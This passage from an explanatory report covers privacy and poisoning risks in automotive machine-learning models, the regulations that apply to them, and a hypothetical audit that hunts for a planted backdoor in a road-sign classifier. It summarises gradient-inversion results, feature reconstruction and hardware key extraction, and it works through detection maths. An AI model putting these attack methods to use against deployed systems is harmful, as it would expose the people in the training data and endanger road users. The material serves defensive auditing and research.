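*Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a survey, warned that inverting a vehicle's models could reveal sensitive locations. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the closest direct test, in *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. They studied models that predict a person's next location from their past ones, using data on 100 users each from New York transport records, Foursquare check-ins in Tokyo and the location-sharing service Gowalla. None of the data came from a fleet of cars, but a carmaker that trained a destination predictor across its customers' cars would use similar data.

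The attacker runs the server and follows the training procedure, but tries to work out each user's location from their updates. Zheng and colleagues made three changes to ordinary gradient inversion. They started each guess from the location recovered in the previous round, since people move continuously. If a guess landed off the road network, they moved it to the nearest road. They also averaged several reconstructions of the same point. They counted a reconstruction as a success if it fell within 500 metres of the true location.

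| Data | Attack | Round 1 | Round 30 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York transport | Adapted to locations | 89.5% | 70.9% | 42.5% |
| New York transport | Original gradient inversion | 78.1% | 46.4% | 26.9% |
| Gowalla | Adapted to locations | 56.2% | 25.0% | 18.7% |
| Gowalla | Original gradient inversion | 28.1% | 17.3% | 15.3% |

Even the unadapted attack did well on the New York data, probably because a location is only two numbers, while an image has thousands of pixels. The success rates fell over time because a model that already fits the data needs smaller corrections, which reveal less. A server operator who kept the updates from the first few rounds could still attack them later. Starting from a model trained on public data might reduce the early leak, though the experiment didn't test this.

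A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.8 square kilometres, which in a city can include thousands of homes. One successful reconstruction therefore wouldn't reveal an address, though in one example the reconstruction came within a metre of the true point. A series of them could show which districts someone sleeps and works in. Adding enough noise for an ε of 1 cut the success rate to between 2% and 11%, but made the model's predictions somewhat less accurate. These results apply to updates sent during training and do not show what someone could recover from the finished model.

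### Driving style

People can be identified by how they drive. *Survey of Automotive Privacy Regulations and Privacy-Related Attacks* (Pesé and Shin, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers told 15 drivers apart with 100% accuracy using 15 of the car's sensors. But this is not model inversion, because whoever does it already has the sensor data.

An attacker could try to invert a model trained to identify drivers, producing the pedal and steering signals typical of one driver. No attack on such a model appears to have been published. Because the model has one class per driver, the result would describe how a particular person brakes and turns, but the attacker could identify that person by name only by comparing the result with other recordings of them.

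A reconstructed speed record could reveal more, since research cited by Pesé and Shin worked out a car's route from its speed alone. They rank location, current speed and steering angle as the riskiest of 20 commonly collected kinds of vehicle data, because each can support an attack on its own. An attacker would need an accurate speed record of one real journey to work out its route, so the typical speed pattern that class inversion produces would not be enough.

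### Pedestrians and number plates

A street-scene model has classes such as "pedestrian", "car" and "traffic light", so inverting a class should reveal only a generic object. Similarly, a number plate reader usually has a class for each letter and digit, so inverting the class "7" gives a 7. A model could still memorise an unusual image, such as a pedestrian in a distinctive costume, and attacks on model updates aim to recover individual images regardless of class.

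*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* includes what its researchers believe is the first test of gradient inversion on object detectors. They attacked three general-purpose designs, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, and gave the attacker the correct labels. All three resisted the attack when participants trained them normally. YOLOv8-nano leaked data only when participants trained it in "inference mode".

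The two modes differ in how certain layers rescale the signals passing through them. In normal training, these layers use the mean and spread of the current batch of images, but in inference mode they use stored averages. Developers sometimes choose inference mode when they adapt a pre-trained model to new data, so an auditor would need to ask about this setting.

The failed attacks were not feeble ones. After each batch, a participant's car typically updates a stored average like this:

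new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch average

The server knows the old average because it sent it, and it receives the new one in return. Suppose the new average gives the old one a weight of 0.9 and the batch average a weight of 0.1. If the server sent 2.0 and got back 2.3, the batch average must have been (2.3 − 0.9 × 2.0) ÷ 0.1 = 5.0. The researchers calculated the exact statistics of the private images this way, then searched for images that matched them. Earlier attacks had used the new average, which still included the old one.

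The same study found that, with YOLOv8-nano, the quantity the attack is meant to minimise differed by only about one part in ten billion between a starting guess and the real image. Single-precision arithmetic can't reliably register such a small difference, so a tester using it could wrongly conclude that a leaky model was safe.

The researchers consider image reconstruction unlikely in modern, well-optimised systems, even when an update comes from a single image. Their assessment excludes servers that secretly alter the model and attackers who use an image generator trained on similar data. The second exclusion matters for cars because anyone can download public driving datasets and train a generator on street scenes.

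### What another car is seeing now

Some experimental cars share what they perceive, so one car can learn about a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. Sending video would take too much bandwidth, so the cars exchange features, the numbers a network calculates partway through processing an image. In *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), these features form a map of the surroundings seen from above. The researchers trained a second network on OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset, to reconstruct the sending car's front camera image from this map.

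The pictures were crude, scoring 0.35 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. They scored 13.4 decibels on a standard measure of pixel error, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21% of the full brightness range. But Wang and colleagues report that details such as a vehicle's type and colour were recoverable, and suggest that criminals could use other cars' features to track a police car without being nearby.

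This attack reconstructs a live input, the scene in front of another car at that moment. It reveals nothing about the recordings that trained the model, so it is not model inversion in the sense used here, although the mathematics is similar. The attacker needs only the shared features and a suitable reconstruction network, so deleting old training data would not prevent the attack.

Wang and colleagues added a small network that disguises the features before the car sends them. The accuracy of the receiving car's map barely changed, at 57.3% on an overlap score. The evidence for strong protection is mixed. They report a significant drop in the quality of the reconstructed images, and FID, which measures overall realism, got much worse. But the similarity score fell only from 0.352 to 0.347, and the typical pixel error rose from about 21% to 23%.

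### How an attacker could get the weights

Staff at a carmaker or supplier may have white-box access as part of their job, and the operator of a federated-learning server has it too. Someone outside the company could steal the weights file or try to extract it from a car.

Researchers from TU Berlin and an independent colleague showed in 2023 that physical access could give them full control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the abstract of their talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, they say they could extract program code, user data and cryptographic keys, including the unique key that identifies each computer to Tesla's servers.

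In *Glitching AP4*, a later set of slides on a newer version of the computer, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues list the key that encrypts the model's weights among the things an attacker can extract. They warn that this threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights". Anyone with the key and the encrypted file could presumably read the weights, though two of the computer's deeper keys seemed safe.

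The team lists no training data among its findings in either document. The user data came from the car itself, and the abstract gives onboard camera recordings as an example of what such a computer holds. An attacker interested in one car's owner could read those recordings directly. Inverting a model trained on millions of street scenes should mostly produce generic objects, so the weights would be more useful for designing evasion attacks, which Kühnapfel and colleagues mention.

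Keeping part of a model secret may help protect against inversion. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* concluded that withholding the first layer appeared to stop some kinds of inversion.

### Easier ways to get the same data

In December 2024, it emerged that the Volkswagen group had left data from about 800,000 electric cars, including some Audis, Seats and Skodas, unprotected online for several months. The data included precise GPS positions and owners' home addresses, email addresses and telephone numbers. gHale reports that the flaw was in a cloud service that received data from the cars, and that ethical hackers found it after a whistleblower's tip, before attackers exploited it.

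The location inversion attack by Zheng and colleagues required control of a training server and produced approximate positions for 100 users, many of which were wrong. The Volkswagen data, by contrast, gave exact positions with contact details attached, and reading it required no knowledge of machine learning.

Flaws in this part of the system are common. Basu and her colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 reported vulnerabilities in automotive software from 2022 to 2024 (University of Gothenburg, *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*). More than a third were in external apps, websites and cloud services, a share that had nearly tripled since the previous decade (McRae, 2026, *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*). Some of the weaknesses were basic, such as passwords unchanged since installation.

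Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45% of the vulnerabilities had a high severity rating. He notes that the study counts reported flaws, not hacked cars, and that the count depends on what researchers and companies look for and disclose. The rising share could therefore partly reflect more people examining cloud services. The rise still suggests that a thief looking for journeys or addresses would do better to start with the carmaker's servers than with its models.

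An attacker would have more reason to use model inversion once the original data was gone. A carmaker can close a leaking server or delete a customer's recordings, but a model trained on that data may already be in hundreds of thousands of cars. If the model had memorised something personal, the company would have to retrain it and replace every copy, and it could not retrieve copies that attackers had already extracted.

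No real-world inversion attack on a vehicle's model appears to be publicly known. The reconstructions described in this section were all research experiments, and none recovered training data from a production car's model. Gupta and Passerone analyse eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision systems, including membership inference and model extraction but not model inversion.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary break-ins. An intruder who copies a customer database may leave traces in the server's logs, but someone who extracts the weights from their own car can invert the model at home, where the carmaker can't detect it. Testers might also miss the risk, since the German audit requirements for AI in cars don't cover privacy.

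## Why are outside machine-learning experts brought in?

The argument for outside specialists is that a model's developers may overlook faults they did not expect, and the officials who approve cars have little guidance on how to examine a model. Some evidence supports both points. The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity requires an official audit but does not require the auditors to know anything about machine learning, so the carmaker or its customer usually decides whether to hire someone who does.

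### Law, contract or choice

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an approval authority must certify a new vehicle type before the carmaker can sell it. The authority can appoint a technical service, often a private testing company, to do the checks. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's cybersecurity regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires such an audit, and a carmaker that fails it does not get approval.

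A customer can demand an audit in a contract. A carmaker buying a lane detector might require the supplier to let a named laboratory examine the weights and the training records. If the supplier refuses, it risks losing the sale but breaks no vehicle law.

A company can also commission an audit voluntarily, in which case it chooses the auditor and the scope and decides whether anyone else sees the results. The same laboratory might do different kinds of audit for different clients, so "audited" means little unless the reader knows who ordered the audit and who received the findings.

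### Blind spots and commercial interests

If the same team chooses the training data and the test data, a situation missing from one will probably be missing from the other. The team's guesses about an attacker also limit what it finds. A team that tested only blue cars, for instance, would have missed the red-car backdoor planted by Zhang, Tian and colleagues.

When Smith and colleagues retested defences against model inversion, the NegLS defence looked strong only until they adapted the attack to it. This shows how much a test's result depends on the tester's effort. These were academic tests, not audits of a carmaker, but a defence's designer still has less reason than an outsider to spend weeks trying to break it.

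Commercial pressure adds to the problem, because finding a backdoor late may mean retraining the model and delaying the car's release. In April 2026 the UK proposed adding a lack of independence between development and verification to a UN list of AI risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises papers on vehicle regulation. Blind spots and deadlines are good reasons to separate testers from developers, but they don't prove that the testers must come from another company. A separate department in the same company could provide some independence, and an outside auditor paid by the carmaker also faces commercial pressure.

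### Models the carmaker cannot inspect

A supplier may withhold a driving system's training data and weights from the carmaker that buys it, especially if the carmaker is developing a rival system, as Hyundai is. An outside auditor can examine the supplier's model in confidence and give the carmaker only the conclusions.

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) argue for outside auditors in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*. They expect most attackers to have only black-box access, because the models in cars are proprietary. But they say an audit should consider the worst case, in which the attacker has the model's weights, so the auditor needs them too. They conclude that a trustworthy, independent third party should do the audit with confidential access to the model. The paper, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, grew out of a workshop of 21 academics, so its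 case for outside auditors rests on expert judgement rather than a comparison of the faults that internal and outside teams find.

Confidential access to a supplier does not solve every problem. In October 2026 the UK and its approval authority, the VCA, considered whether suppliers could obtain approval for an automated driving system separately from the car. GlobalAutoRegs lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments among the benefits they identified. The difficulties included withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. A carmaker could install an approved system while knowing less about it than if it had assessed the system itself.

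### Skills that vehicle testers may lack

Regulation 155 requires authorities and technical services to have staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, but it does not mention machine learning. A backdoor in a model's weights involves no faulty code, so a tester who can find an open network port or a weak password may not know how to look for one.

In March 2025 the UK, also speaking for Germany, asked the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, to set up a working group on AI. According to the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". A year later, Sweden's representative told the forum that it still needed to clarify how these bodies should assess AI. The shortage of guidance is therefore the best documented reason for seeking outside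 help.

Hiring a machine-learning expert solves only part of the problem, because the expert also has no agreed standard to test against. A committee at the international standards body ISO began work on a technical report about evaluating AI safety in road vehicles only on 2 June 2026, according to *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards institute.

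The expert may also know too little about cars. A machine-learning specialist who finds that a detector misses a vehicle in one lidar scan needs a vehicle engineer to explain whether the tracking software or the radar would compensate for the miss. A team with both is therefore more useful than a machine-learning specialist working alone.

### Evidence for regulators and insurers

Regulators already check carmakers' claims about conventional cybersecurity. Under Regulation 155, the authority or technical service must test a sample vehicle to confirm that the carmaker has implemented the security measures it documented. It may work with the carmaker on this test, so the test is not fully independent.

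An insurer would have a similar interest in outside evidence. Ordinary crashes are spread over time, but a backdoor in a model is present in every car that runs it, and an attacker could trigger it in many of them in the same week. The insurer could not foresee this from past claims. Regulation 155 gives insurers no right to see the findings of an official audit, so an insurer that wanted evidence would have to ask for it as a condition of cover.

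### The case for keeping the work in-house

Outside audits cost money and cannot test everything. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that a complete search for weaknesses is possible in principle but impractical, so an auditor must balance running time against the chance of finding a fault. A carmaker that updates its models several times a year would also have to pay for repeated audits or accept that the last one covers an old version.

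A carmaker might reasonably spend its money on something other than outside machine-learning experts. Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade attacks on a scale from I, a weakness shown on a task unrelated to driving, to IV, a reported weakness in a car on the road. All but one of the poisoning studies they list are at level II, meaning researchers attacked a task relevant to driving but not a vehicle. The exception, an attack on lane detection, reached level III because researchers tried it on a small test vehicle. Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no real incident, and they report that conventional security flaws seem more common in practice. A company whose servers still have default passwords should change them before it pays anyone to search for backdoors. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor.

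A white-box audit can expose secrets because it gives another organisation access to the model's weights and perhaps to recordings of members of the public. If the auditor takes copies away, thieves could steal them from the auditor as well as from the carmaker. The carmaker can reduce this risk by making the auditor work on the carmaker's computers, but it then controls the equipment used in its own audit. Under Regulation 155, carmakers and suppliers must provide enough information for proper checks even when it is a trade secret, and the authority must keep it confidential.

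Fernández Llorca and colleagues say that audits for the risk of theft of a model or non-sensitive training data can be optional and internal, because they regard such theft as the company's own concern. They want a thorough audit wherever users' privacy may be at stake, and tests for existing backdoors on every production model.

Internal teams also know things that an outsider would need months to learn, such as which firm labelled a batch of clips or why someone removed a group of images. They can act earlier too, which matters because some defences work only if the developer builds them in during training. Fernández Llorca and colleagues prefer such defences to later repairs. An auditor who arrives a month before release can do little more than recommend a delay.

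These are strong arguments for a good internal team, but they don't show that one is enough. Outside experts add most where the internal team is weakest, which is in checking its own assumptions and examining models that a supplier won't share with it. The internal team can test every new version, while outside specialists examine the riskier versions and the team's methods.

### What the rules cover

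The rules and standards differ in legal force, and few of them mention either attack.

| Rule or standard | Legal force for cars | Who audits | What they audit | Poisoning or inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Approval authority or technical service | Security management, documents and a sample vehicle | Names neither |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | The company, its customer or a hired assessor | Cybersecurity engineering | A general method, not specific to machine learning |
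| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | The company, its customer or a hired assessor | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The UN's AI group draws on it in a risk catalogue that includes poisoning |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force in early December 2026 | Approval authority or technical service | Safety management system, safety case and tests | Official summaries mention neither |
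| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Countries must first bring it into national law | Depends on national law | Much the same as Regulation 185 | Official summaries mention neither |
| EU AI Act | Indirect, through vehicle law | Depends on the vehicle rules | Requirements for high-risk AI | Names poisoning and "confidentiality attacks" |

Regulation 155 involves two approvals. Auditors from the authority or its technical service first examine the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, which is the set of processes for finding and reducing risks from a vehicle type's development until no cars of that type remain in use. A carmaker that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the auditors then check the risk assessment, security measures, test results and management of supplier risks, and they test a vehicle. They concentrate on the risks that the carmaker's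 assessment rated as high, so they may not test for poisoning if the assessment overlooked it.

A carmaker must consider every threat in a long list annexed to the regulation. The list contains the word "backdoors", but only as a way for an intruder to get into a server. Several entries come close to data poisoning without fitting it exactly.

Suppose a dishonest employee at a labelling company plants a backdoor in a model that reads road signs. One entry covers staff who abuse their access to servers "related to vehicles in the field", but a labelling platform may never communicate with a car. Another entry covers software engineered to enable an attack, which describes a poisoned model well, but it only requires developers to follow good cybersecurity practice.

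A third entry that might apply covers software that an attacker corrupts before an update, for which the annex requires secure update procedures. A digital signature would not catch the poisoned weights, because the carmaker itself would have sent them and the signature would be valid.

Model inversion fits the annex less well. The annex covers theft of proprietary software and unauthorised access to the owner's private information, but inversion may expose other people, such as a cyclist whose face is in the training data. An attacker also does not need to open a protected file of personal data, because inversion works from the model's weights or outputs.

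A general clause in the regulation partly fills these gaps by requiring carmakers to consider "any other relevant risk". The authority must also refuse approval if it receives too little information to assess the vehicle's cybersecurity. It could therefore ask about poisoning now, but the auditors' skills matter a great deal because an authority that does not understand poisoning could approve the car without raising the subject.

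Authorities can learn from each other's methods. At least 14 days before an authority first grants an approval under a new method, it must upload a description of the method to a shared database, and other authorities may comment. If one country's authority began asking for evidence about training data, the others would see how it did so.

After approval, carmakers must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their defences still work. They must also tell the authority about changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority decides whether to order more tests. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model counts as such a change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, adopted amendments to Regulation 155 on software identification and updates.

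### Two voluntary standards

ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to manage cybersecurity when designing, producing and maintaining a vehicle's electronics. Regulation 155 does not require carmakers to follow it and mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know. A company can use the standard's general method to analyse a poisoned dataset, but someone on the team has to think of that threat first.

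ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is closer to the subject because it concerns the models themselves, but safety engineers mostly study unintended errors. A check for mislabelled images may catch careless poisoning but miss correctly labelled poison from an attacker who knows about the check.

Both standards can become binding through a contract. Regulation 155 encourages this because it requires carmakers to show how they manage risks from their suppliers, and the simplest way to get the evidence is to demand it in the purchase contract. A supplier may then face an audit that no law directly requires.

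### The automated-driving rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 approved two closely matched sets of rules for self-driving cars. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that 12 parties, including the EU, China and the US, voted for the global regulation and three abstained.

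Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the wait at about a month, but the formal treaty notice (United Nations, 2026), which is the better authority on this point, gives countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

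The rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The safety management system covers how the company develops, tests and looks after the driving system throughout its life. UN News reports that this management system must undergo an audit. In the safety case, the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities will also use simulations, track tests and drives in traffic, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*.

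Reviewing a safety case gives an auditor more room to ask about poisoning than a fixed braking test would. If the safety case relies on a pedestrian detector's test results, the auditor can ask why anyone should trust the detector's training data. But an auditor who doesn't ask may accept a well-written argument that omits poisoning. Model inversion is harder to address in a safety case, because a leak of faces or journeys doesn't necessarily make a car drive dangerously.

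The details are still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in a paper for an October 2026 meeting that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them. At the same meeting, Japan proposed considering specific requirements for end-to-end systems because it was concerned that investigators could struggle to trace the cause of an accident. A backdoor would make that harder, since the car might behave normally whenever investigators tried to reproduce the crash without the trigger.

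In November, GRVA submitted a guidance document on both sets of rules. It covers topics including the evidence manufacturers should provide and how to structure a safety case. The document should help authorities apply the rules consistently, but guidance alone cannot give their staff experience with poisoned models.

### The UN working group on AI

The working group that the UK and Germany proposed has been developing the missing frame of reference since 2025. Its tasks are to review existing research and standards, write guidance, report to WP.29 and consider what further work is needed. The EU insisted from the start that the group's findings should not stop countries from proposing binding rules.

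In April 2026 the group produced a catalogue of 23 risks, arranged by the stage of a model's life at which they arise. The summary on the GlobalAutoRegs website includes data poisoning, insufficient testing and a model's declining accuracy as road conditions change, but does not mention model inversion. For each risk, the catalogue lists documents that may help manage it, including ISO/PAS 8800, the EU AI Act and a NIST risk framework.

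The catalogue gives an auditor a reason to ask about poisoning but does not oblige a carmaker to answer. Its contents were still being negotiated. In the industry's own contribution that month, the trade bodies OICA and CLEPA identified 14 risks. GlobalAutoRegs records that in May, Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements for datasets, test criteria and checks throughout a vehicle's life. An American carmakers' group wanted neutral language that would not pre-empt future regulation.

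In October, the Netherlands proposed that authorities examine how a company manages AI, from collecting data to monitoring models in use, instead of setting technical tests for each product. This would address the complaint about cost, because companies would not need a new approval for every model update. But auditors who checked only management could find excellent records of where each clip came from and still miss a doctored sign that a customer's car had filmed.

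The group plans to submit its reference document to WP.29 in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The document will be guidance, so making any of it compulsory would require a separate decision to change the vehicle regulations.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is much more explicit about these attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and "confidentiality attacks". The article does not use the term model inversion, but recovering private training data is clearly an attack on confidentiality.

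Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's driving model, because the Act leaves vehicles largely to the EU's existing approval laws. The Act does require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. The Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), are older than the Act, so the Commission would have to amend them to add any such requirements.

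The Act's link to vehicle law also depends on whether a model counts as a "safety component". Fernández Llorca and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft, found the term hard to apply to cars. Under EU machinery rules, a safety component is something the machine could work without, such as an emergency stop, but a self-driving car needs its perception model both to work and to be safe. The researchers argue that driving models should qualify, while comfort and entertainment functions are not relevant to safety. A voice assistant might then fall outside the definition even though it handles more personal data than a lane detector.

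In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A delay would matter less for cars than for many other products, because those duties apply to carmakers only if the Commission writes them into vehicle rules.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need an authority's approval before selling them. In January 2025, the road-safety agency NHTSA proposed a partial exception, a voluntary programme called AV STEP. According to NHTSA, companies that joined would have needed independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases and whether they followed industry standards.

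NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the US voted for the global regulation with its audited safety management system. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the agency expected few companies to take part. Industry groups had complained about the reporting burden, and some commenters had concerns about the independent assessors. The National Safety Council, by contrast, wanted the programme to be mandatory. This suggests that few companies will join a voluntary scheme if they think an audit costs more than it is worth.

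The vote on the global regulation does not make its audit compulsory in the US. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country should start a national process to adopt some or all of the rules. A country that concludes it cannot adopt them must notify WP.29 in writing and give the reason.

Federal oversight currently depends heavily on monitoring cars after they reach the road. Companies must report certain crashes. From mid-June to the end of 2025, they reported 517 involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By July 2026, follow-up inquiries had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. Crash reports can reveal a dangerous pattern, but they come too late to prevent the first crash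 and would rarely show whether an attacker had altered the training data.

In March 2026 NHTSA also began work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, such standards must be objective, and manufacturers must be able to check their vehicles against them. An agency can easily write a test of whether a car stops for a pedestrian, but a test for a backdoor with an unknown trigger is much harder to write.

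The agency is separately updating its 2017 voluntary guidance. Its suggested topics include safety cases and safety management systems, but not machine-learning security. In spring 2026 a House committee passed the BUILD America 250 Act, a broad surface transportation package. Its provisions on autonomous trucks would require a manufacturer-led safety case instead of a federally driven safety standard, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

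## What would an auditor test?

None of the rules described so far specifies how to look for a backdoor or a privacy leak in a driving model. To illustrate how a laboratory might do it, suppose a carmaker wants to buy two models from a supplier and hires an outside laboratory to examine them first. The sign reader sorts images of German road signs into 43 classes, and the supplier trained it on 200,000 images. The driver monitor uses a cabin camera to identify what the driver is doing, such as watching the road, drinking or holding a phone. The supplier trained it on 40,000 short clips of 2,000 volunteers. The audit's figures are invented, but the results for named tools come from published experiments.

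### Scope, access and pass marks

The laboratory and the carmaker first agree on a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. Here there are two attackers. A dishonest labeller at a contractor can change the images and labels in their own queue, and wants the car to misread any sign with a certain sticker. A car owner who has extracted the weights wants to find out who the volunteers were. The carmaker must also decide whether to treat the supplier as a possible attacker. If it does, the laboratory can't rely on records that the supplier could have rewritten.

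*Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues from the French research project PRISSMA, says the scope should name the AI subsystems under test and justify any exclusions. It should also divide the work between audit, simulation, tests in a controlled environment and tests on open roads.

In this audit, the laboratory tests the sign reader mainly for poisoning and the driver monitor mainly for privacy. An attacker who poisoned the driver monitor would still have to get a trigger into the cabin. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, a team from the BSI, the parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik rated attacks on driver monitoring as unrealistic (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023). The team left privacy for later research, so its rating does not cover the risk to the volunteers' privacy.

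The access that the supplier grants determines which tests are possible.

| Access | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Tracing samples, searching for poison, comparing reconstructions with real images |
| Weights | Trigger reconstruction, white-box inversion |
| Training code and computers | Repeating parts of the training, poisoning a test copy, planting marker records |
| Logs and staff | Finding out who changed what, and whether people follow the written procedure |
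| Queries only | Black-box membership inference, copying the model and inverting the copy |

For each requirement, Alagarswamy and colleagues choose and justify the parameters, describe the test, and then give a verdict of pass or fail. Some of their tests produce a number, such as accuracy in simulated heavy rain, for which they set a pass mark of 90%. Others rely on evidence, such as documents showing that the developer separated the training and test data properly.

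The laboratory should set its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise it could adjust them just enough to pass a model that its client wants to buy.

### From the recording to the released weights

The laboratory picks 300 training images at random and asks the supplier to show where each came from, who or what labelled it and which programs changed it afterwards. If all 300 have complete records, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the images lack them, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But 1% of the 200,000 training images is 2,000, more than enough for a backdoor. If the dishonest labeller had poisoned 400 images, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them 55% of the time. The laboratory therefore also traces extra samples from the riskiest sources, such as the contractor.

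Next, the laboratory lists every account that can change images, labels or the labelling software, and compares the list with the people who currently need that access. It also uses an ordinary labeller's account to try to edit a clip in someone else's queue, then checks whether the log recorded the attempt. In this audit it finds that a contractor who left eight months ago can still log in.

Clean training data is little use if the supplier ships a different model from the one trained on it. The simplest check is to compare the hash of the released file with the hash recorded at the end of training. The hashes will also differ if the supplier converted the weights to a less precise format for the car's computer, so in that case the auditor repeats the conversion and compares the hash of the result with that of the released file.

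Matching hashes don't show that the recorded training run produced those weights. The laboratory could repeat the whole run, but the result would rarely be identical, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding errors build up. Another check needs less computation and uses the intermediate versions that developers save during training. The laboratory restarts from a few of them, trains briefly on the recorded data and checks whether each result is close to the next saved version. This should expose a swapped model or a large undeclared dataset, but it could miss a few hundred undeclared images, which might change the weights by less than the normal variation between runs.

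### Searching the data for poison

If the laboratory has the training data and the weights, it can examine the list of numbers the network computes for each training image just before the final classification. A backdoored network responds to the trigger, so the numbers for a poisoned image often differ from those for most other images with the same label.

The spectral signature method looks for such images one label at a time. Let g(x) be the description of image x, μ the average description for its label and v the direction in which the descriptions for that label vary most. Each image gets the score

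score(x) = (v · (g(x) − μ))²

Suppose the sign reader's descriptions had only two numbers, one for features of a 100 km/h sign and one for a yellow sticker. Of the 8,000 images labelled "100 km/h", 7,600 are correctly labelled and have descriptions near (5, 0). The other 400 are stop signs with stickers and have descriptions near (1, 4). The average is (4.8, 0.2), so a correctly labelled image scores about 0.08 and a poisoned one about 29. Sorting by score puts the poisoned images at the top of the list, even though the laboratory did not know what to look for. Real descriptions contain hundreds of numbers, and correctly labelled images vary, so the two groups' scores can overlap.

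Activation clustering uses the same descriptions but splits each label's images into two groups by similarity. For "100 km/h", the groups might contain roughly 7,600 and 400 images, and a reviewer would look through the smaller one. Some labels have legitimate subgroups, such as illuminated signs, so a small group doesn't prove that the data was poisoned.

Both methods fail if the network represents poisoned and clean images similarly. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plots the representations from several backdoored networks, and for some of those networks the two kinds of image are inseparable.

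In the hypothetical audit, the search finds that the highest-scoring images labeled "100 km/h" are stop signs with yellow stickers, all of which went through the departed contractor's account. The usual next step, given in University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023), is to remove or relabel such images and retrain the model. Before doing this, the laboratory wants to know whether the released model learned the trigger.

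### Reconstructing a trigger for 43 sign classes

Trigger reconstruction needs the weights and some correctly labelled images, but no training data. In the best-known version, *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the attacker's chosen class. Getting a clean model to classify all other signs as "100 km/h" takes a large change to each image, while in a backdoored model it takes a change no bigger than the trigger.

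For each candidate class t, the laboratory searches for a pattern p and a mask m that

minimise the sum of L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p; w), t) over images x from the other 42 classes, plus λ × (size of m)

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original image and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The first part of the formula steers the search toward changes that make the model classify the images as class t, and the second keeps the changed area small. The laboratory runs the search once for each of the 43 classes and compares the sizes of the masks.

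The images are 32 pixels square, or 1,024 pixels in all. Suppose the median mask covers 64 pixels, and the median distance from that value is 9 pixels. Multiplying 9 by 1.48 gives 13.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation but less sensitive to extreme values. The mask for "100 km/h" covers only 16 pixels, so its anomaly index is

(64 − 16) ÷ 13.3 ≈ 3.6

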